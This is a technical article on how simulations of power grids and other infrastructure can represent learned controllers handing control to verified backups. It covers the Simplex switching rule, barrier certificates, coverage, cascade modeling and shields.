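# Modeling runtime fallback from learned controllers to verified backups in infrastructure simulations

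## Learned controllers with backups, and how simulations represent them

Power grids, water networks and vehicle fleets depend on controllers, which are programs or devices that repeatedly read sensors and adjust equipment to keep some quantity within limits. Most controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote. A learned controller is trained instead, and is usually a neural network that learns from simulated or recorded operation. It can run the equipment more cheaply or smoothly than written rules do, but nobody can prove a typical one safe. Engineers who want the better performance add simpler parts around it. A monitor checks at each step whether the learned controller may stay in control. If the check fails, a switch gives control to a backup controller, a conventional design with a safety proof that holds under stated conditions.

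This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. It began as a way to run any fast but unverified controller, and Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) adapted it to neural networks in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their version can return control to the neural network after the backup takes over, whereas in the traditional version the backup keeps control permanently. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, put a Simplex layer at the bottom of their scheme for vehicles and robots that contain large AI models.

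A simulation of a grid with many learned controllers has to represent how they fall back to verified backups, and a careless choice of representation can determine the result in advance.

### One control step on a feeder

A feeder is the local line that carries power from a substation to a few streets or a small town. Its voltage drops when customers draw a lot of power and rises when rooftop solar panels push power back. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, give the typical tolerance as 5% either side of the nominal value. A voltage controller keeps every point on the line within that band using a transformer with adjustable taps, capacitor banks that raise the voltage locally, batteries, and the inverters of solar panels. Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant, which here is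 the feeder with its wires, customers and devices.

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, simulates a controller of this kind in hourly steps. In each step, the learned controller receives sensor readings of the voltage at each junction, the charge in each battery, the tap and capacitor positions and the output of local generators, along with forecasts of load and sunshine. It then computes a full set of commands for the hour. The monitor scores these commands before they reach any equipment, using a group of neural networks that predict how well a given action will turn out. In one of Zhang's test cases, five networks each make four predictions with a random few of their internal units switched off, and the score measures how widely the 20 predictions scatter. If the scatter reaches a fixed threshold, the switch discards the commands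 and calls the backup, an optimization program that looks for the cheapest commands within the distribution network's limits for that hour. Otherwise the learned commands go through. The next hour begins after the devices have moved and the voltages have settled.

Other monitors check the physics directly. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, built one for a solar inverter in a microgrid, a small power grid that can run disconnected from the main grid. Their switching logic uses the state of the plant, the neural network's proposed action, and which controller is in charge. It switches from the neural network to the backup when the proposed action might take the plant out of the recoverable region (the states from which the backup can still keep things safe). It switches back only when the plant is comfortably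 inside that region again. Akter and Nazaripouya run a trial power-flow calculation on each proposed action during training, and a program simulating a human operator corrects the action if any voltage would leave the allowed band.

These studies use similar terms for backups that differ in design and in what has been proved about them. Damare and colleagues use a droop controller, a simple proportional rule long used in power systems, and have a safety proof for it. Zhang's optimizer satisfies the limits in its own simplified equations one hour at a time, with no proof about later hours. Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, runs a learned frequency controller on a 140-bus model of the northeastern North American grid (a bus is a junction in the network). Its backup is an ordinary tuned industry controller with no proof, and the paper's argument is only that performance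 then falls no lower than current practice. Where the controllers run also matters. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, keep the neural network and the backup in isolated compartments of one computer, because the software that runs neural networks fast is exposed to attack and erratic in its timing.

### Outside the training data

Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs are good on the situations in the training set, but it doesn't constrain the outputs in other situations. The network still produces a tap position for any input, with no sign that the input was unusual. Zhang lists ways a feeder can end up outside the training conditions: a heat wave that raises air-conditioning demand, storm damage to solar panels, cables whose electrical properties shift as they age, and falsified sensor readings. The network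 can then issue a command that overloads a line or pushes voltages out of bounds.

Unfamiliar states can occur even within the conditions a system was designed for. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, start from the operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which the designers argue that the system is safe. Their example is a traffic-sign reader for cars on European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain, and no safety guarantee covers it. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few images of it. The reader may also fail to learn a sign with plenty of training images because of how the developers tuned the training. Measuring only distance from the training data gives a detector no basis for flagging that sign.

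Shamseldein's results show that it is hard to predict where a learned controller will fail. The controller was built for a grid with reduced inertia, the stored rotational energy of heavy generators that slows changes in frequency. On that grid, with an inertia constant of about 3.1 seconds, the safety checks sent control to the backup 1.6% of the time. On the original grid, at about 5.2 seconds, they did so 99.9% of the time. More inertia makes frequency easier to hold, so the learned controller was nearly useless on what should have been the easier problem. Shamseldein attributes this to the network specializing in the grid it trained on. That may be right, but the training data had varied the inertia between 3 and 8 seconds, which includes 5.2. At 2.1 seconds, below that range, the backup took over only 11.5% of the time, so distance from the training range was a poor guide to failure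 here.

### Cascades, and a utility with 200 feeders

Cascading failures are a larger concern than bad voltage on one feeder, which is a local problem. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Dai, Preece and Panteli, 2022) uses the North American grid reliability body's definition of a cascade, the "uncontrolled successive loss of system elements" after an incident at any location. For example, a line trips, its power moves to other lines, one of those overloads and trips, and so on.

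Cascade size is the number of units, or the amount of service, lost in the chain of failures that follows the first. For a power grid, the usual measures are unserved demand in megawatts and the number of lines lost. The average summarizes either measure poorly. Dai and colleagues simulated 1,000 random pairs of simultaneous outages on a synthetic 200-bus network with about 1,480 MW of demand, and found a mean loss of 47 MW but a mean of 417 MW over the worst 5% of cases. The simulations included only conventional equipment (overload relays, automatic load shedding and generator protection) and no learned controllers.

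How fast a cascade grows depends on its propagation rate, the average number of further units that each failed or switched unit causes to fail or switch. At a rate of 0.5, eight lost units lead to four more, then two, and the cascade dies out. Above 1, it tends to grow until it runs short of units. Dai and colleagues estimate a similar rate for line outages. They group outages less than a minute apart into generations, then divide the average number of outages in one generation by the average number in the generation before. In their simulations, the rate climbed over the first six generations, so an estimate from the opening minutes would have been too low.

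A hypothetical utility has 200 feeders, each serving about 5 MW at peak, for a total of 1,000 MW. The utility trained one neural network to control voltage and copied it onto every feeder. Each feeder also has its own monitor and its own conventional backup, which consists of a tap changer that steps up or down when the local voltage stays outside a band, plus droop control on the inverters. All the feeders connect to the same transmission network, so if many of them change their demand for reactive power (the part of the current that supports voltage without delivering energy) at the same moment, the voltage changes on all of them. Cascade size is the number of feeders whose customers lose supply. The event of interest is a hot evening with a load pattern that the training data never contained.

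### Three levels of detail

The most faithful option is to run the real controller code inside a dynamic simulator, a program that solves the plant's equations through time. Dai and colleagues describe the basic loop for cascades, in which the simulator starts from an initial outage and steps the equations forward until a relay crosses its threshold. It then carries out that relay's action, checks whether the network has split into islands, and resumes. To add the 200 feeders, a modeler would call the neural network, with its actual trained weights, the monitor and the backup at each control step. Damare and colleagues took this approach for a microgrid in RTDS, an industry simulator that runs in real time, and Shamseldein took it in ANDES, an open-source simulator.

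Simulation at this level is too slow to cover large networks fully. The 1,000 outage pairs on the 200-bus network took 14.8 hours on a desktop computer, even with a coarse time step of 0.1 seconds. A 2,000-bus network has more than two million possible pairs, which would take over three years at the same speed, and each simulation of the larger network is slower. Dai and colleagues ran 2,000 of these pairs, and the estimate of average loss was still rising. A longer time step saves less time than one might hope and can miss events. At 0.3 seconds, the estimated average loss on the small network fell from 47 MW to under 40 MW because the simulator missed some of the load shedding. It could also miss a brief disturbance during a handover, the transfer of control from the learned controller to the backup.

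Testing real controller code also proves little if the simulated plant is too simple. Zhang's controller is real, but the plant is an hourly power-flow calculation, so every handover is instantaneous by construction. Shamseldein's simulation forces generation to match demand at each step, which holds the frequency near 60 Hz whichever controller is in charge. A rough handover could hardly have shown up in that simulation. In 19 of the 20 tests in which a line tripped, the power-flow solver failed to converge and gave no answer. Shamseldein plausibly blames the solver, but many cascades start with line trips.

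A cheaper option keeps the plant's equations and replaces the controller code with a state machine, a short list of conditions that the controller can be in and rules for moving between them. Phan and colleagues already write their system this way. The plant follows $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is its state and $a_t$ the action, and a two-valued variable determines whether $a_t$ comes from the neural network or the backup. Two values are enough for a proof that the switch works. A cascade study also needs the ways in which it fails, which takes at least five:

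| Condition | What drives the feeder | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned control | The network's commands | An alarm, or a fault that raises no alarm |
| Undetected fault | The network's commands, now harmful | A late alarm, or a relay that trips the feeder |
| Handover | The last command, frozen, or a blend of old and new | The backup gains full control |
| Backup control | The backup's commands | A return to the network, or a disturbance beyond the backup's range |
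| Backup overwhelmed | The backup's commands, with devices at their limits | The disturbance passes, or relays cut customers off |

Simulating 200 copies of this machine takes much less computation than running 200 neural networks and their monitors. However, the modeler must specify behavior that running the code would have shown, such as how often a fault escapes the monitor and whether a faulty network freezes at one tap position, drifts, or swings between extremes. If the same hot evening would cause errors in all 200 networks at once, the simulation reproduces this only if the modeler includes it.

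The crudest representation is a single number. Reliability engineers call it coverage, and Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, define it as the probability that a system recovers when a fault occurs:

$$c = P(\text{system recovers} \mid \text{fault occurs})$$

In a cascade model, the simulation makes a random draw for each feeder whose learned controller fails, and the fallback works with probability $c$, called coverage. In *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, a study of flight controls with conventional redundant hardware, Wu lists the factors that affect coverage: missed detections, false alarms, wrong diagnoses, slow or violent transients, and running out of spares. Wu also warns that coverage varies with the scenario and with time and is hard to estimate. In the aircraft data, it drops from 0.992 with four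 computers intact to 0.75 with one.

Small gaps in coverage greatly reduce reliability. Wu shows that when $n$ redundant units each fail at rate $\lambda$ over a mission of length $T$, the probability of system failure is roughly $n\lambda T(1-c_0)$, where $c_0$ is the coverage of the first failure and is not extremely close to 1. With four units, a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours, a one-hour mission and $c_0 = 0.992$, the probability is about three in a million. Extra spares do not help, since they only raise $n$. Wu found that cutting the computers from four to three slightly improved reliability.

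Coverage need not be a guess. Geist, in *Sufficiency and Necessity in Reliability Modeling*, describes how to derive it from a detailed model of the recovery. Solve that model on its own to get the distribution $F_R$ of the recovery time, then compute the chance that recovery finishes before another fault arrives, at rate $\gamma$:

$$c = \int_0^\infty e^{-\gamma r}\, dF_R(r)$$

If recovery times are exponential with rate $\delta$ and new faults arrive at a constant rate $\gamma$, the coverage, or probability that recovery finishes before another fault, is $\delta/(\delta+\gamma)$. In Geist's example of two groups of three processors, recovery takes half a second on average and components fail about once in 40,000 hours, so a second fault interrupts recovery fewer than two times in 100 million. Geist cites a proof that replacing the recovery process with a single coverage probability never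 overstates the reliability of the full model. If a new disturbance hits a feeder every minute on average on a bad evening, and recovery takes half a minute on average, the same formula gives a coverage of only two thirds. A coverage value measured on calm days would not reflect this drop. A single coverage value also omits the timing and size of the disturbance that a successful handover still causes, both of which affect neighboring feeders.

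### What instant replacement assumes

The easiest way to simulate fallback is a rule that replaces the learned controller with the backup whenever the learned controller misbehaves. In the five-condition machine, this rule jumps straight from learned control to backup control and skips everything in between. It assumes that detection is perfect, so no feeder ever has an undetected fault; that handovers cause no transients, so 200 simultaneous handovers disturb the transmission network no more than one does; and that the backup always copes, even on the hot evening that caused the trouble. Coverage is then exactly 1, and a learned controller's failure can never start or feed a cascade. Such a simulation can't show that fallbacks limit cascades, because it assumes they do.

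The remaining assumption is that units fail independently, and setting coverage below 1 does not remove it. Suppose the hot evening makes all 200 learned controllers fail and coverage is 0.99. If each fallback succeeds or fails on its own, about two feeders fail to recover, and the chance of ten or more is under one in 20,000. Suppose instead that the fallbacks share a flaw, such as one monitor threshold copied onto every feeder, so that they all work or all fail together. The average loss is still two feeders, but there is now a 1% chance of losing all 200. Wu lists independent failures among the assumptions of the reliability model, and Geist's fixed fault rates also exclude a shared flaw, so neither calculation accounts for losing all 200 feeders at once.

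## The Simplex rule for switching to the backup

A simulation without instant replacement needs a rule for when the monitor takes control away from the learned controller. The standard rule came from work on software reliability. Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, questioned the common belief that diverse ways of building software make it robust, and proposed forward recovery, in which a simple component keeps a complex one in check. Ordinary software can often recover backward by restoring a saved state, but nobody can restore a feeder's voltages from a minute ago. In a physical plant, the simple component has to take over from whatever state the complex one has left.

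The Simplex architecture was originally meant to let engineers safely upgrade a control system while it was running, according to *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025). If a plant's equations and limits are all linear, an engineer can get both the backup and the switching rule by solving a linear matrix inequality, a standard type of optimization problem. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that nonlinear plants have no such direct method. Voltage control is nonlinear because power depends on products of voltages.

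Adding neural networks to the architecture did not change the rule, which uses only the proposed action and a model of the plant. Phan and colleagues added a way to return control to the network and a way to retrain it. While the backup controls the plant, their system computes the action the network would have taken, simulates it for one step, and trains the network on the outcome, penalizing any action that would have triggered a switch.

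### The recoverable region

Phan and colleagues illustrate the recoverable region with a ground rover whose backup simply brakes as hard as it can. From speed $v$, with maximum deceleration $a_{max}$, the rover needs a distance

$$d_{br}(v) = \frac{v^2}{2a_{max}}$$

to stop. If the nearest obstacle is farther away than that, the backup can prevent a collision, and all such states together form its recoverable region. A rover one meter from a wall that needs two meters to stop hasn't hit anything yet, so its state is safe, but it is not recoverable.

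For the general definition, let $f(s,a)$ be the plant's next state after action $a$ in state $s$, let $\beta(s)$ be the action that the backup takes in state $s$, and let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region $R$ is the largest set of states for which

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s)) \in R \qquad \text{and} \qquad R \cap U = \emptyset.$$

If the backup takes over while the plant is in $R$, the plant stays in $R$ and remains safe indefinitely, because $R$ contains no unsafe state. $R$ is specific to the backup and the plant. For example, a rover with weaker brakes has a smaller $R$.

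### The forward rule and its theorem

Damare and colleagues state the rule for a plant that moves continuously while its controller acts once every $\eta$ seconds. The monitor must switch if the proposed action could take the plant into an unsafe state at any moment during the step, or could leave it in an unrecoverable state when the step ends. In symbols:

$$\mathrm{Reach}_{\le\eta}(x,u)\cap U \neq \emptyset \;\;\lor\;\; \mathrm{Reach}_{=\eta}(x,u)\not\subseteq R \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \mathrm{FSC}(x,u)$$

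Here $x$ is the current state and $u$ is the proposed action. $\mathrm{Reach}_{\le\eta}$ is the set of states the plant could pass through during the step, and $\mathrm{Reach}_{=\eta}$ is the set of states it could be in at the end. When the forward switching condition (FSC) is true, control goes to the backup.

The monitor must switch to the backup whenever switching is necessary, but it may also switch when it isn't. Phan and colleagues check only the state at the end of each step, which is enough for a plant whose state changes in discrete jumps. On a real feeder, the voltage could cross the limit and come back within one step, and a simulator that checks only end states would record that step as safe.

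The rule depends on the proposed action as well as the state. Suppose the rover is moving at 2 m/s, can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², acts every 0.1 seconds, and has an obstacle 2.40 m ahead. It can stop in 2.00 m, so it is inside the recoverable region. If the learned controller proposes full acceleration, the rover will cover 0.205 m in the step and reach 2.1 m/s. It will then need 2.205 m to stop and have only 2.195 m left, so the monitor switches to the backup. If the learned controller proposes to coast, the rover will end the step needing 2.00 m to stop with 2.20 m left, so the learned controller stays in control.

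Phan and colleagues list a check that takes less computation and doesn't depend on the proposed action. The designer shrinks the recoverable region in advance by the farthest any action could move the state in one step, and the monitor switches to the backup whenever the current state lies outside the smaller region. A simulation needs only one comparison per step, but this monitor would switch the rover to the backup even if the learned controller had proposed to coast.

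Any rule that satisfies the forward condition keeps the plant safe forever if the plant starts in a recoverable state. To prove this, suppose the state is recoverable when a step begins. If the rule doesn't fire, the learned controller's action keeps the plant safe during the step and leaves it in a recoverable state, so the same argument applies to the next step. If the rule fires, the backup takes over in a recoverable state, and by the definition of $R$ the plant stays safe from then on. Damare and colleagues rely on *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, for the full proof. The proof uses no property of the learned controller, so the result holds for a well-trained network, an untrained one and one under attack.

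The premise about the starting state may fail in a cascade study, because the initial outage can throw a feeder out of its recoverable region before any controller has acted. The outage can also change the region, since a feeder with a tripped line obeys different equations. The theorem does not cover a feeder that starts outside its region, and a modeler who lets its fallback succeed anyway is again assuming the result. The modeler should test each feeder's state immediately after the initial outage, against the equations that now apply. If the state lies outside the exact region, the feeder will eventually become unsafe under the backup. However, the modeler will usually have only a proven part of the region, and the backup may still keep the feeder safe just outside that part.

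The theorem also does not cover some fallbacks that look similar. Zhang's is one example, because wide disagreement among network predictions does not necessarily mean that the system is near the edge of a recoverable region. A simulation can still include such a fallback, but its success rate has to come from experiments.

### Barrier certificates

For most plants, nobody can write down $R$ exactly, and computing reachable sets at every control step is expensive. Damare and colleagues avoid both problems with a barrier certificate, a function $h(x)$ of the plant's state. It is negative at every unsafe state, and while the backup is in control it satisfies

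$$\nabla h(x)^T f(x,u) + \sigma(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

In this continuous version, $f(x,u)$ is the rate at which the state changes, so the first term is the rate at which $h$ changes. Because $\sigma$ is increasing and $\sigma(0)=0$, the condition limits how fast $h$ can fall, and this limit shrinks to zero as $h$ does. If $\sigma(h)=h$, for example, then $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-t}$, so $h$ stays positive if it starts positive. All states with $h>0$ therefore lie inside the recoverable region.

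The paper's definition also requires $h$ to be non-negative at every safe state. Read literally, this requirement would make practically every safe state recoverable, which is wrong for the rover beside the wall. The proof of the switching rule doesn't need it, and the paper's certificates start as an ellipse well inside the voltage limits.

That ellipse comes from a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls over time while the backup is in control. An optimizer expands the ellipse as far as the conditions allow. The method works only for polynomial equations, but a change of coordinates puts the droop controller's equations into that form exactly. Damare and colleagues also tried a small neural network as the certificate. The network can serve this purpose because, before anyone relies on it, an optimization program checks whether it meets the conditions at every state. Any counterexample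 goes back into training.

Given $h$, the monitor has to predict whether it will still be positive one step ahead if the plant takes action $u$. A Taylor series does this:

$$\hat h(x,u) = h(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h^{i}(x,u)}{i!}\,\eta^i$$

where $h^i$ is the $i$-th time derivative of $h$ under that action. The series stops after $n$ terms, and the error from stopping there is at most

$$\lambda(u) = \sup_{x \in A} \frac{|h^{n+1}(x,u)|}{(n+1)!}\,\eta^{n+1}.$$

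The admissible region $A$ is a box with a lower and an upper bound on each state variable. If $\hat h - \lambda$ is positive, $h$ will be positive at the end of the step.

The error bound holds only while the plant stays in the box $A$, so the monitor must check that the plant cannot leave during the step. For each variable, $\mu_{dec}(u)$ and $\mu_{inc}(u)$ are the most it could fall or rise in one step at the fastest rate anywhere in the box. Raising each lower wall of the box by $\mu_{dec}(u)$ and lowering each upper wall by $\mu_{inc}(u)$ gives a smaller region, $A_r(u)$. A plant that starts a step inside $A_r(u)$ cannot leave $A$ before the step ends. The monitor therefore switches to the backup if either $\hat h(x,u) - \lambda(u) \le 0$ or $x$ is outside $A_r(u)$.

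For example, let $e$ be a feeder's voltage deviation in percent, with a limit of 3, and suppose the backup can reverse any drift at once. Then $h(e) = 9 - e^2$ is a valid certificate. If the learned controller proposes an action that raises $e$ by 0.2 per step, the first-order prediction of $h$ at the next step is $9 - e^2 - 0.4e$, and the error bound is 0.04. At $e = 2.7$, the prediction minus the error bound is 0.59, so the learned controller stays in control. At $e = 2.8$, the difference is zero, so the monitor switches to the backup one step before the deviation would reach the limit.

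The proof seems to have a small gap because it treats the predicted value at the end of the step as a lower bound for the whole step. This fails if $h$ dips below zero and recovers before the step ends. Such a dip is unlikely over a few milliseconds, and a modeler can close the gap by using the lowest predicted value within the step.

The test takes little compute because the monitor only evaluates expressions derived before the simulation starts. Damare and colleagues derived the expressions for $h$, $\lambda$ and $\mu$ in MATLAB and built them into the simulator as C code. The certificates are polynomials with 41, 67 or 92 terms, depending on how many power sources the microgrid has. Two hundred such tests per control step would add little load to a simulator that is already solving the network's equations.

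This shortcut makes the test cautious because $\lambda$ and $\mu$ use the worst rate anywhere in the box, even when the rate at the plant's current state is lower. The test also becomes much more cautious as the time step $\eta$ grows, because Damare and colleagues use a fourth-order series, which makes $\lambda$ grow with the fifth power of $\eta$. Their control period is 3.2 milliseconds, whereas the cascade simulations of Dai and colleagues advance in steps of 0.1 seconds. Running the test at the longer step would multiply $\lambda$ by about 30 million, and the monitor would probably always switch to the backup. The modeler has to run the test at the controller's own period inside each larger step, or fit a simpler trigger to it beforehand.

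### The microgrid experiment

Damare and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The learned controller regulates the solar inverter's voltage, which must stay within 3% of 0.48 kV to be safe. Each run lasts 10 seconds in the RTDS simulator, and the control period is 3.2 milliseconds, the longest time step the simulator permits. The neural network has four hidden layers of 128 units and trained for about two hours on a million one-step samples from a simpler MATLAB model.

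In 100 runs with only the solar inverter connected to the main grid, Damare and colleagues found that the network brought the voltage to within 0.001 kV of its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 milliseconds for the droop backup. The switching rule never triggered in these runs, so they provide no information about its timing.

For the timing test, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a deliberately bad controller that sends constant commands that keep pushing the voltage up. Averaged over 100 runs from random starting voltages within 1% of nominal, the switch came after 127.4 steps, at 0.4921 kV. Without it, the voltage would have crossed the upper limit of 0.4944 kV after 130.2 steps, just under three steps (about 9 milliseconds) later. With the neural network certificate, the switch came at 0.4923 kV, about two steps before the violation.

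Both certificates are valid, and the switch came 0.7 steps later with the neural one, so at least that much of the original lead was unnecessary. The leads don't measure the exact excess, because even an ideal rule would switch before the violation, at the edge of the recoverable region, to leave the backup some room.

The lead in volts is a poor guide to the lead in time. Over the first 127 steps, the voltage rose by about 0.0001 kV per step, and at that rate the remaining 0.0023 kV would have lasted 24 steps. It lasted fewer than three, so the voltage must have been rising much faster by the end. A simulation that reduces the rule to a fixed threshold of 0.4921 kV will time the switch correctly only for disturbances that accelerate in a similar way. The threshold also depends on the backup. The droop control here acts through an inverter within milliseconds, but part of the backup on the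 hypothetical utility's feeders is a tap changer, which typically waits tens of seconds before it moves. To protect against a disturbance too large for the inverters, the rule would have to switch far earlier.

Damare and colleagues attacked the network by starting from 100,000 states and shifting its inputs in the direction most likely to mislead it. They found eight dangerous errors with the solar inverter alone, six with the diesel generator added and five with the battery as well. From each of these 19 states, the network broke the voltage limit when it ran alone but never did with the switching rule in place.

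The low error rate is partly due to training, in which the reward included a penalty of 1,000 for any action that would trigger the rule and a bonus of 100 for reaching the target voltage. Phan and colleagues tested such a penalty on an inverted pendulum, a standard balancing problem. When training replaced every unrecoverable action with the backup's action and the networks learned from the replacement, they proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. When training instead kept the unrecoverable actions as penalized examples, the networks proposed none. A simulation of 200 feeders could therefore show constant fallback or almost none, depending on a training choice that the paper describing the controller may barely mention.

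The 2022 proof assumes that the plant follows the designer's equations exactly, but even the simulated plant doesn't. RTDS includes transmission line dynamics that the MATLAB model leaves out. When the backup was in control, the voltages in the two models differed by 0.04% on average with the solar inverter alone, and by up to 0.21% with all three power sources. That 0.21% is almost half of the 0.46% gap between the switching voltage and the limit, although the gap comes from a grid-connected test.

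Damare and colleagues addressed this in a November 2024 revision, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*. It allows an approximate model with a known error bound, and it covers plants that change between modes, as a battery does between charging and discharging. According to a Stony Brook University seminar notice (2023), the certificate's definition, its derivation and the switching condition must all account for the error bound. The journal version (2025) reports an average lead of a few control periods before a violation, which agrees with the earlier two to three steps. The revision also adds experiments on a complex model of a real microgrid, so 0.4921 kV is best read as specific to the 2022 test.

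### Rules that compute more during operation

Yang and colleagues also use a barrier certificate, but without the Taylor series. At each control step, their monitor computes the states the plant could reach before the next step and checks that $h$ is positive at all of them. Maderbacher and colleagues describe the usual way to compute this set, which is to cover every possible trajectory with a chain of simple convex shapes. Simple shapes overestimate the set, and more complicated ones take longer to compute. This rule should switch later than the Taylor test because it starts from the current state and not from the worst point in a box. Damare and colleagues compare the two rules only on computation, and evaluating a polynomial takes much less.

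The modeler should give the monitor its own plant model with realistic errors. If the monitor instead tests the proposed action by running a copy of the simulated plant one step ahead, and the equations have no randomness, its prediction will be perfect, unlike any real monitor's. The discrepancies between MATLAB and RTDS are a reasonable starting point for the size of the errors.

Mehmood and colleagues propose Black-box Simplex, which doesn't require a backup that has been verified in advance. In a car, for example, the learned controller proposes a command at each step, such as holding the current speed. The backup acts as a planner and extends that command into a full sequence that continues with braking, steering to the roadside and stopping. The monitor checks the sequence, by simulation if the plant is deterministic and with reachable sets if it isn't. If the check succeeds, the monitor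 stores the sequence and carries out only its first command. If the check fails or takes too long, the car follows the rest of the stored sequence, which has already passed its check. When only the last command is left, the monitor repeats it for as long as necessary.

The safety theorem for this design instead requires that the system start with a stored sequence that is safe forever and that the monitor accept only such sequences. The plant then stays safe whatever the learned controller and the planner produce. A monitor that rejected every new sequence would also satisfy the theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove a result they call transparency. If every command from the learned controller is recoverable, the planner always finds a safe sequence when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence, then the learned controller's command runs at every step. With a perfect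 planner and monitor, the switch to the backup comes at the last possible moment. With a weaker planner it comes earlier, because the monitor switches whenever the planner fails to find a safe sequence, even if one exists. In a simulation with 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, the design kept all of them at least 1,500 feet apart, while the neural controllers alone let two aircraft collide.

Black-box Simplex suits vehicles better than feeders. A parked car can stay parked, so its last command is safe to repeat forever. A feeder's load keeps changing, and no single tap position keeps the voltage within limits for every possible load. The closest equivalent to parking is disconnecting the customers, which counts as damage in a cascade study. The method also requires a lot of computing. If each of the 200 feeders checks a plan 20 steps long, the simulator has to run 4,000 extra feeder-steps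 for every step of simulated time. Each check must also allow for whatever the other 199 feeders might do to the shared transmission voltage. If the modeler bases that allowance on ordinary days, the monitors will approve plans that fail when many feeders switch at once.

Maderbacher and colleagues keep the verified backup but let the region where it is proven safe grow. Before operation, their method computes the states that the backup can reach from a starting set and looks for a fixpoint, a set that further computation no longer enlarges. A fixpoint that contains no unsafe state becomes the first recoverable region. Each approximation adds some error, which tends to make this region too small, so the monitor at first switches earlier than necessary. Whenever the learned controller proposes an action that would leave the region, the backup takes control, and the system then examines the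 states the action would have led to. If it can prove that the backup is safe from those states, it adds them and everything reachable from them to the region, and allows the next such action. If it can't, it searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that steers the plant back into the known region.

The method can also enforce time limits, such as requiring voltage to return to its band within ten seconds of leaving it. This matches how utilities think about voltage better than a rule that allows no excursions. The method requires the plant to be modeled as a set of modes with linear equations.

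In a cascade simulation, this rule makes a feeder's behavior depend on its history, so two feeders with identical software can switch at different voltages because one has operated through more unusual evenings. The modeler would have to simulate a long stretch of normal operation before the first outage to give each region time to grow, and the number of proofs during operation should fall over that period. But normal operation enlarges the region only around the states that the learned controller visits. On a hot evening unlike any in the feeders' history, the monitors would still be using something close to the small initial region and would switch early.

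## Shields that correct single actions

Unlike the Simplex rule, which takes control away from the learned controller, a shield leaves it in charge and changes only the unsafe action. If the controller proposes an unsafe tap position, the shield sends a different one to the tap changer, and at the next step the controller proposes an action as usual. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) describes two places to put a shield. A post-shield sits after the controller and corrects its output, while a pre-shield sits before the controller and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield suits an already trained network, because the way it chooses actions can stay the same.

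Tap changers and capacitor banks move in steps, and a program can derive a shield for them by solving a game. Inverters and batteries accept a continuous range of commands, and a shield for them usually solves a small optimization problem at each step.

### Shields derived from a game

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed the method for computer hardware that is too complex to verify. An engineer writes a few critical rules, and a program builds a component, the shield, that enforces them whatever the hardware does. The paper's example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The lights must never be green for both roads, and they must be red for both when an emergency vehicle approaches. The shield must also change an output only when necessary, and as little as possible, because otherwise a shield that always showed red to both roads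 would be acceptable.

The program turns the rules into a game between the controller and its environment. In each round, the environment makes a move, such as sending an emergency vehicle, and the controller chooses an output. The winning region is the set of situations from which the controller can ensure that it never breaks a rule, whatever the environment does. The shield passes any output that keeps the game in the winning region and replaces any other. The winning region is at least as large as the recoverable region of any particular backup, because it includes every situation that some controller could handle.

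Suppose a feeder's voltage must stay within 5% of nominal, one tap move shifts it by 2%, and the tap changer must rest for one step after each move. Load and sunshine can also shift the voltage by up to 1% either way in each step. In whole percentages, the feeder has 22 situations within the limit: 11 voltages, each with the tap changer ready or resting. The program removes every situation where no action is sure to lead to one that remains. At +5% with the tap changer resting, the controller can't prevent a further 1% rise from breaking the limit, so the program removes that situation and the matching one at −5%. The other 20 all have a safe action and form the winning region.

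Now suppose the learned controller proposes to raise the tap when the voltage is at +2%. The voltage would end the step between +3% and +5%, so a one-step lookahead check would approve the move. But the tap changer might then be resting with the voltage at +5%, a state outside the winning region. The shield therefore replaces the raise with a hold, the closest allowed move.

One correction can lead to more, because the controller's later commands may assume that the equipment carried out the original command. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues therefore define a k-stabilizing shield. After a violation, it may change the controller's outputs for at most k consecutive steps before it must pass them through unchanged. If a second violation occurs during those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its changes small.

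For some systems, no k is large enough. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a drone that must leave a restricted zone within two steps. The flight planner commands it to stay, so the shield overrides the command and moves it out. The planner keeps issuing waypoints as if the drone were still in the zone. The drone can't fly directly to them from where it is, so the shield has to change those commands too, with no guarantee that it can ever stop.

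Humphrey and colleagues propose an admissible shield for such cases. If the shield can guarantee that corrections will end within some number of steps, it guarantees the smallest such number. If it can't, it picks the correction that could end soonest if the planner sends helpful commands, such as an order to loiter while the drone catches up. An admissible shield also handles new violations during the recovery.

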